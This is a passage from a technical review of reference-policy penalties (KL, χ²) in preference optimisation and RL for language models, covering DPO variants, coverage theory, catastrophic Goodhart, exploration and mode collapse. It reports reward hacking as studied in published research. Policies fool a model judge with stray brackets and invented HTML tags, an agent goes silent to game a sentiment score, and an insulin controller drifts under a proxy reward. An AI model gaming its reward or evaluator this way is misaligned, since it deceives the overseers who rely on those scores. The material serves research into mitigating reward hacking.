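In the earlier three-response example, B was a good response, C exploited an error in the reward model, and no strength of KL penalty brought the mean gold reward above about 0.32. The combined penalty gives these results:

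| β | Probability of C, KL only | Gold reward, KL only | Probability of C, combined | Gold reward, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | −0.85 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

C still takes over as β approaches zero, but its probability now grows slowly enough for B to gain most of what A loses.

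### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the combined penalty into a training method, χPO, with a one-line change to DPO that replaces log z with z + log z for each response in the loss. They also clip the difference in implicit reward between the two responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. They keep the KL term because a pure χ² penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula linking reward to z no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this.

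Their main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy, whose coefficient is C. With high probability, χPO's gold reward falls short of the other policy's by at most an amount of order

√(C/n) + βC + 1/(βn),

where n is the number of comparisons. The term βC is the cost of too much caution, and 1/(βn) is the cost of over-optimisation. The best β brings the total down to about √(C/n), so matching a policy with a coefficient of 10 takes about ten times as much data as matching one with a coefficient of 1.

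The theorem has limited practical use because a developer would have to know C to choose the best β, and Huang and colleagues have no way to find that β from data. The formula also omits some large factors, including e^(2·R_max), which is about 3,000 when R_max = 4. The theorem therefore describes how the need for data scales, not how many comparisons are enough.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap between DPO and χPO with four responses. The reference policy gives half its probability to a safe response worth 0.5 and nearly all the rest to a response worth 0. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. With n = 10,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, in which case the data contain no evidence about which one is good. If the reward model wrongly favours the worthless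 one, then at β = 0.054 DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of about one half, while χPO's gives it about 0.0005. A larger β would protect DPO in this example, but they also construct a more elaborate one in which no β does.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, with three runs per setting and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
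|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings the two methods are indistinguishable, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that its performance degrades less at bad settings. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because at any given β χPO adds a χ² term to DPO's KL penalty, and its policies stayed closer to the reference. Even so, χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

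The theorem assumes that every policy training could produce has bounded implicit rewards on all responses, including those absent from the data. This assumption may not hold for language models. χPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the recorded pairs, so it has the same rank deficiency unless the model itself bounds the implicit rewards.

### A cheaper form of pessimism

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term is another way to make DPO pessimistic. Llama 3.1's developers use this term to keep preferred responses probable, which limits how much probability can shift to responses that the data don't cover.

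Earlier proofs gave this combination, DPO+SFT, a single-policy guarantee, but they assumed that the model class is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its policies. Language models with a fixed architecture don't satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails. In their four-response example, the two candidate policies differ only in which rare response they favour, and the reference gives both rare responses the same probability. The supervised term is therefore equal for both policies and cannot help to choose between them.

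*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) compared this kind of pessimism with other corrections to DPO in an experiment on about 7,000 pairs. Pessimism alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 5.5% against a GPT-4 model. A version that also corrected for mislabelled pairs and long answers scored highest.

### When another model wrote the data

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. Developers often use existing datasets generated by other models, in which case staying close to the reference no longer means staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that χPO, like DPO and IPO, can fail in this case.

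In one example, the initial model gives three responses equal probability, and the dataset contains many comparisons of good responses but only one involving a poor response. If the poor response's reward is lower by 1, people will still prefer it 27% of the time, and one such preference is enough to make these methods raise its probability. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy loses more than 0.15 of gold reward on a 0-to-1 scale, however large the rest of the dataset is. For χPO, the proof covers β up to 1/3. A good response that rarely appears in the data may also lose its only comparison, and training then damages an initial model that was already good. DPO+SFT has this problem too.

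Rashidinejad and Tian also object that in Huang and colleagues' four-response example, DPO changes the parameters for responses that never appear in the data, which gradient training would not do. Their own example avoids this. Their method, POWER-DL, gives more weight to well-covered responses and gradually adjusts the labels of pairs that look untrustworthy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.

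Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, try to restore the guarantee for such datasets. They use UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose output probabilities developers cannot obtain. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into a few subsets and trains a separate DPO policy on each, using small add-on weights. To generate text, it assigns each response the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. A response is then likely only if every policy gives it a relatively high probability, much as an ensemble of reward models can score a response by its lowest reward.

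Exact sampling from this combination is slow when the policies disagree, so the main experiments applied the rule token by token. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below compare each trained model, at its best epoch, with its own starting point.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

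DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. These experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, which treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table. The amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and that number is enormous for a language model. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general models when nobody knows how the data were generated.

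### What theory still offers the KL penalty

The KL penalty looks better in theory when it is combined with explicit pessimism. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, lower each estimated reward according to how poorly the data determine it, then apply the ordinary KL penalty. This method needs only single-policy coverage, and halving the permitted shortfall roughly doubles the number of samples needed instead of quadrupling it. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient in this setting. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known results for KL without pessimism need either all-policy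 coverage or an amount of data that grows exponentially with 1/β.

These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two groups measure success differently. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by gold reward alone, while Zhao and colleagues use the penalised objective, which also rewards staying near the reference. Under that objective, χ² does even better and needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition, because its curvature doesn't shrink as z grows.

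Sampling from the policy during training also weakens the coverage requirement. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof that offline DPO needs the data to cover all policies, whereas online reinforcement learning needs them to cover only policies near the reference. Online training applies the KL penalty to the policy's own outputs, so the penalty can keep the policy near the reference.

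Nearly all of this theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee, even when it only has to choose between two candidate models of people's preferences.

### Rare but enormous errors

In the coverage results, R_max limits the gold reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider reward errors that have no practical limit. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and look at how the error is distributed over the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed, as with financial returns, if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

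Suppose that the reference produces some response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10⁶. A policy raises its probability to one in ten thousand and scales down the other responses in proportion. The mean proxy reward rises by

(10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶) × 10⁶ = 99.

Raising a response's probability to 10⁻⁴, 100 times its value under the reference policy, adds 10⁻⁴ × log 100, or about 0.00046 nats, to the KL divergence. The other responses reduce it by about 0.0001, leaving 0.00036 nats. The penalty would outweigh the gain in proxy reward only if β exceeded 270,000. The gold reward barely changes, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are as good as before.

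To add c to the mean error, a policy must put a probability of about c/t on responses with errors above t. If the reference produces such responses with probability F(t), the cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / F(t)].

With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the KL divergence needed to raise the mean by c approaches c nats as t grows, so targeting ever larger errors does not reduce it. With a heavy tail such as F(t) = t^(−3), it falls towards zero. Raising the mean by 100 then requires about 0.003 nats at t = 10⁶ and about 0.000005 at t = 10⁹.

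Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution of proxy rewards, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its mean cannot rise above the reference policy's as the KL shrinks to zero. They call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The problem isn't specific to KL, because under slightly stronger assumptions, including independence between error and gold reward, keeping only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold also fails to improve the gold reward.

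The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Training may instead increase both the reward and the KL, in which case the gold reward could still improve. They suspect that a fixed KL budget would be unsafe, because a policy can move to more extreme errors without increasing the KL, whereas improving its responses uses up the budget.

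The result reverses if errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. If the gold reward also has no upper limit, its mean under the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls, and over-optimisation never begins. Light-tailed errors are not enough without independence. Suppose that gold rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model is exactly right except on responses with gold rewards within 1 of the mean. On these middling responses, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward, yet almost all of the very highest proxy rewards go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting them brings no gain.

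To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched adversarially for strings that Starling would overrate. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out larger errors elsewhere.

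Heavy tails are therefore probably not why gold reward rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute this pattern to dependence between error and gold reward, because the features that produce high errors may also make responses worse.

Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary over-optimisation, which occurs in the three-response example even though no reward exceeds 4. It also causes problems where the true payoff is heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid its largest losses. A χ² penalty helps as long as the errors have finite variance, because the mean error can rise by at most the errors' standard deviation times √χ². In the one-in-a-million example, the standard deviation is 1,000 and χ² is 0.0098, so the limit is 99, which is exactly the rise that occurs. The protection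 weakens as the variance grows, and it disappears when the variance is infinite.

### A reference policy that allows bad behaviour

A reference policy trained to imitate people can give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable reinforcement learner will find and exploit that probability.

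Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose that trusted people never take some harmful action and that the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from people to imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes the harmful action.

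The rest of their argument concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and then predicts actions that maximise the agent's reward. Both fit all the evidence so far equally well. The second loses weight only because its program is longer, and it needn't be much longer, since instructions such as "maximise this reward after that event" can be short. If these instructions add 20 bits, a policy that follows them has a KL of at most 20 × log 2, about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime.

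More data would barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring however much data is collected, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe KL budget grows more slowly with the amount of data than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a similar weakness appears in practice. They used the pretrained model Mixtral as the reference policy and trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, also played by Mixtral. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it either kept the agent from learning anything or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They therefore built the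 agent so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token episode.

At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing as well, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and staying silent added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies and so increased the reward. At 10 nats, it was silent less consistently.

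GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that a budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model that imitates them. Lengthening the episodes under the same total budget lowered the KL per token, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A low KL per token therefore gives little assurance about an agent's behaviour over a long interaction.

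The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, but it doesn't show that near-optimal policies are simple in general, and the conversation was hardly unprecedented. In addition, most developers use a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, which might not become silent so easily.

Cohen and colleagues propose regularising to a more cautious imitator. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, the imitator uses 0.001. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability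 than people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to people.

PEPO applies a similar minimum to DPO policies, but it rescales the result, whereas the cautious imitator would ask for help. Nobody knows how to compute that imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a first step, though they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic. Their approach might also keep a system from doing much better than the people it imitates.

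### Penalising actions or the states they lead to

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes to its actions can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, so a penalty on the difference between their actions stays low, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

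They propose penalising differences in the states that the agent reaches. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it encounters over time. They assume that, over the reference's occupancy measure, the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation r above zero. If P and G are the two rewards, each shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference, then

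P = r·G + √(1 − r²)·N,

where N is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as before, a new policy can raise the mean of N by at most √χ², with χ² now measured between occupancy measures. Rearranging gives their theorem:

gain in G ≥ (1/r) · [gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation must raise the gold reward by at least half a standard deviation. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this relation. The theorem guarantees that the policy is better than the reference only when the right-hand side is positive.

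Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median gold reward over five runs in four of their environments. Higher scores are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control | Chatbot |
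|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

In the pandemic and glucose simulations, penalising only actions prevented disaster but barely improved on the reference policy. Penalising both states and actions improved on the reference policy in every simulation. The choice between KL and χ² mattered less, and in the chatbot experiment the gap between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The table shows each method at the penalty strength that did best on the gold reward, which a developer would not have.

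The chatbot column has no occupancy results because a chatbot that answers a single prompt reaches no state beyond its own response, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They differ once a language model holds long conversations or uses tools, because what happens next depends on other people and programs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as developers train such agents.

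## What the penalty costs in exploration, diversity and performance

The reference penalty discourages any response that the reference policy rarely produces. This is useful when the reward model overrates a bad one. But some of the best responses are also rare, and the penalty discourages them just as strongly.

### How far ahead a rare response must be

By the earlier odds formula, the log odds between two responses under the penalised optimum π* equal their log odds under the reference plus the difference in reward divided by β. A response B therefore becomes as likely as a response A when

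r(B) − r(A) = β · log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)].

Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.5 and response B a probability of one in a million. A is then 500,000 times as likely as B, and the natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.1, so B's reward must exceed A's by 13.1β for the optimal policy to make them equally likely. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, almost no response has an advantage that large. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.66 is enough. The same calculation applies to whole classes of response, such as all the proofs that use a certain method, if every member of a class earns the same reward.

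GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this formula on a small simulated problem in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the trained policy's preference switches between them at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy preferred the response that was more likely under the reference policy at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward response at β = 0.10.

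The formula does not depend on why a response is rare. In the earlier three-response example, the penalty at β = 2 usefully held the overrated response C to 6%. If C had deserved its score of 4, the same penalty would still have held it to 6%, and the policy would have averaged 0.62 when 4 was available. Choosing a strong penalty therefore means assuming that high scores for rare responses are usually wrong.

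### Why a weaker penalty does not find rare responses

Lowering β makes rare responses worth adopting, but reinforcement learning rewards only the responses that the policy samples. Even when β is zero, a one-in-a-million response has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Until it appears, the policy can become more likely to produce it only by learning from similar responses.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that poor exploration can be a serious problem for online DPO, in which each round adds a comparison between two new responses from the current policy. For any β below about 0.087, the paper constructs a problem with only two possible responses in which online DPO can run for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds with every policy falling at least 1/8 short of the penalised optimum. The probability of this failure does not shrink with β.

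| β | Lead that a one-in-a-million response needs over one with probability 0.5 | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.07 | 36 billion |

Lowering β reduces the reward advantage that a rare response needs to be worth adopting, but it doesn't make the response easier to find. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find it grows exponentially in 1/β. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β·log(1/p). If p = exp(−1/(8β)), this penalty is 1/8, so the response is worth adopting if its reward is higher by more than that. But sampling from the reference produces it only about once in exp(1/(8β)) attempts.

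Sampling from the current policy therefore explores only passively. Xie and colleagues point out that offline DPO has the same problem. This problem is separate from offline DPO's reliance on old data, because online DPO fails here even though its data are always fresh.

### Exploration bonuses

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. In each round, it compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference. It then minimises the DPO loss over all the comparisons so far, plus

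α · Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum runs over the responses ỹ that came from the reference and α sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term makes familiar responses less probable, which frees probability for unfamiliar ones.

The term also has a more precise justification. At the optimum, a response's reward equals its implicit reward plus β log Z(x). Once the comparisons have settled the reward of a familiar response, lowering its probability requires a larger Z(x), which amounts to assuming that some other response is better than any seen so far. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy earns a high reward if the assumption is right, and if it is wrong, the next comparisons correct it and the policy stops producing that response.

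XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference with coverability, which measures how well the best single distribution would cover every policy the model can represent. With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response probability one half covers both. This holds even if the reference produces one of them once in a million times. The number of comparisons XPO needs grows in proportion to coverability and doesn't grow exponentially as β falls. But the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss in every round, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β approaches zero.

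XPO was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model in place of human labellers and the reference fixed throughout. On AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4 and the same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, XPO raised the starting model's score from 73.5 to 76.0, while the version without the bonus lowered it to 72.9. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because win rates on the chat benchmarks could differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds.

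Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time, in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* and *Self-Exploring Language Models*. According to Xie and colleagues, both helped in experiments. The theory for the first covers only linear models and still depends exponentially on the penalty strength, while the second has no guarantee on how much data it needs.

### Why a penalty can also speed up learning

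Other theoretical work suggests that the penalty helps learning. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that halving the permitted shortfall on the penalised objective only doubles the data needed.

The reason follows from an earlier result. A policy π̂ falls short of the best possible penalised objective by exactly β·KL(π̂‖π*). If π̂ is the optimum for an estimated reward with small errors, this is approximately

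(variance of the errors under π*) / (2β).

At β = 0.5, estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 produce a shortfall of 0.04, and halving the errors reduces it to 0.01. The variance of the errors is typically inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so the shortfall is too. Without a penalty, the policy picks the response with the highest estimate, and a wrong pick can produce a shortfall as large as the error itself.

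This advantage shrinks as β falls, because β is in the denominator. Part of it also comes from the penalised objective being an easier target. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than every other response, the penalised optimum at β = 0.5 gives it a probability of only about 7 in a million. A method that never finds this response loses almost nothing on the penalised objective, even though it misses a full unit of gold reward.

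The two kinds of theory therefore apply to different penalty strengths. With a strong penalty, the policy can learn its target from modest data with little exploration. When the penalty is weak, the target may include responses that the reference hardly ever produces, and the penalty does not help the policy find them. Xie and colleagues expect that tighter guarantees are possible when β is large.

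### The cost with a sound reward and with a hackable one

Ackermann and colleagues measured how the penalty helps and hurts performance on the same task under two rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using a version of GRPO. In one set of runs, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the problem and the correct answer, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for following the required format. For both sets of runs, the table gives accuracy on test problems, measured against the correct answers.

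| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | Penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the unpenalised 1.5-billion-parameter model ended far below its starting accuracy. Policies trained this way learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, so the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The penalty prevented this collapse, but the penalised model still finished 17 points below its counterpart trained with the rule.

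Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how likely the reward is to fail. In the larger model's results, the penalty raises expected accuracy if there is even a 1% chance that the reward is as hackable as this judge. For the smaller model, the chance would have to be about 70%, because the penalty lowered accuracy more with the rule and raised it less with the judge. These break-even points are only illustrations. Ackermann and colleagues ran the smaller model with three random seeds, and its gain with the judge was within the variation between seeds. They ran the larger model once per setting and did not tune β for this task.

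The penalised target probably doesn't explain the smaller model's performance loss with the rule. A correct answer earned up to 2 points more than a wrong one, so at β = 0.05 the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by as much as e^40. The target would therefore be nearly perfect even for a problem that the starting model almost never solves. More likely, the penalty slowed training towards that target. Putting the penalty in the loss function may also have hurt performance, since Shah and colleagues' experiments produced better models when it was in the reward.

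*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for the difference between the two sizes. It suggests that a penalty helps a capable starting model to generalise but may hinder a weak one by restricting its updates too much. The smaller model began at 3% and the larger at 37.5%, which fits this account, although two models are too few to confirm it.

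With learned reward models, the penalty helped at every size tested. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions, this time tuning β and stopping each run early, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the models' answers with reference answers. The penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion.

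Developers of reasoning models, whose rewards mostly come from rules, now often omit the penalty. Lambert writes that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses during training less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe therefore uses β = 0.

### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty preserves diversity. Korbak and colleagues presented it as the solution to distribution collapse, also called mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalised objective itself causes this collapse at the settings developers commonly use.

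Both positions follow from the odds formula. Any positive β keeps some probability on every response the reference can produce, as Korbak and colleagues say. But when β is very small, the optimum is in practice a single response. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimum makes the higher-scoring response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as probable as the other.

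Verifiable rewards cause a different problem, because every correct answer usually earns the same reward. Two correct answers therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If one correct method of solving a problem was 15 times as common as another, it stays 15 times as common. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but does not change that ratio.

GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated the loss of variety by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. Across several penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The collapse was more severe than their theory predicts, since the optimal model would have kept the starting model's odds between the two numbers.

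Training itself can widen the gap between the probabilities of two correct answers. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. In the simplest model of policy-gradient training, each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6, so the first rises at 0.18 and the second at only 0.06. The gap keeps growing until the policy stops making mistakes. The penalty pulls the odds between the two answers back towards their original value, but its strength is proportional to β, which may be tiny. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also argues that collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that insufficient exploration and weak regularisation do not fully explain it.

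### Reversing the divergence

Some researchers blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, and swapping its arguments gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Textbooks often describe the reverse KL as concentrating the policy on a single mode, or cluster of responses, and the forward KL as making it cover all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of GRPO and similar methods to this concentrating effect of the reverse KL.

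GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook description applies when the model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible model can match a target with many peaks under either direction of the penalty. They also show that reversing the penalty does not change the relative odds of equally rewarded answers. In their account, the reward, the reference and β affect how varied the optimal policy's answers are far more than the penalty's direction does.

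Experiments nevertheless favour a forward KL penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, which falls when a policy loses some of its ways of solving problems. Pass@k fell in models trained with a reverse KL penalty or no penalty, and after training these models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. The forward penalty preserved several styles of solution, while the reverse penalty left only one.

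The disagreement largely disappears once the optimum is considered separately from the training that leads to it. The optimum under either penalty preserves the reference's odds between equally good answers, but the penalties differ greatly in how strongly they discourage dropping one. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.01, dropping it completely adds only about 0.01 nats to the reverse KL. The increase in forward KL is about 0.08 nats when the trained policy's probability for that answer falls to one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Forward KL therefore counteracts any tendency of training to neglect less common answers much more strongly. However, it also lets rare responses with inflated scores gain probability more easily, as the three-response example showed.

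### Changing what the penalty protects

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum treats all good responses equally. Their method, MARA, picks a threshold for a good response and finds the good response z that the reference makes most probable. Every other good response y then receives the reward

r(x,z) + β · log[π_ref(z|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The extra reward exactly offsets the penalty on rare responses, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA ended close to an even split.

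On creative questions, the results depended on the measure of variety. The average number of meaningfully different answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.62 after the better version of MARA, each with a standard error of about 0.25. On other measures, variety of wording rose after every kind of training but variety of meaning fell, by the same amount for GRPO and this version of MARA.

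MARA also removes the protection against reward errors that comes from a response's low probability under the reference policy, so it suits rewards that a developer can trust. In the three-response example, with a threshold of 1, MARA would treat both B and the overrated C as good. At β = 2, C's probability would rise from 0.06 to 0.29, as high as B's, and the mean gold reward would fall from 0.32 to zero.

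A less direct change penalises only the loss of variety among correct answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy doesn't by itself mean correct answers have become less varied. Suppose the reference gives ten answers equal probability and two are correct. A policy that gives only those two, each half the time, has lost 1.6 nats of entropy but no correct answers. Its KL divergence from the reference is also 1.6 nats, so the ordinary KL penalty penalises it for becoming accurate. The paper's conditional KL penalty compares only the policy's and reference's distributions over correct answers. These are the same here, so the penalty would be zero. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, the conditional penalty gave better results than an ordinary one of similar strength.

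### Forgetting

Staying close to the reference also tends to preserve the model's other abilities, a benefit unrelated to reward errors. Training on a new task often damages skills a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning for some copies and reinforcement learning (GRPO) for others, then tested them all on unrelated abilities. Among copies that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning forgot much less.

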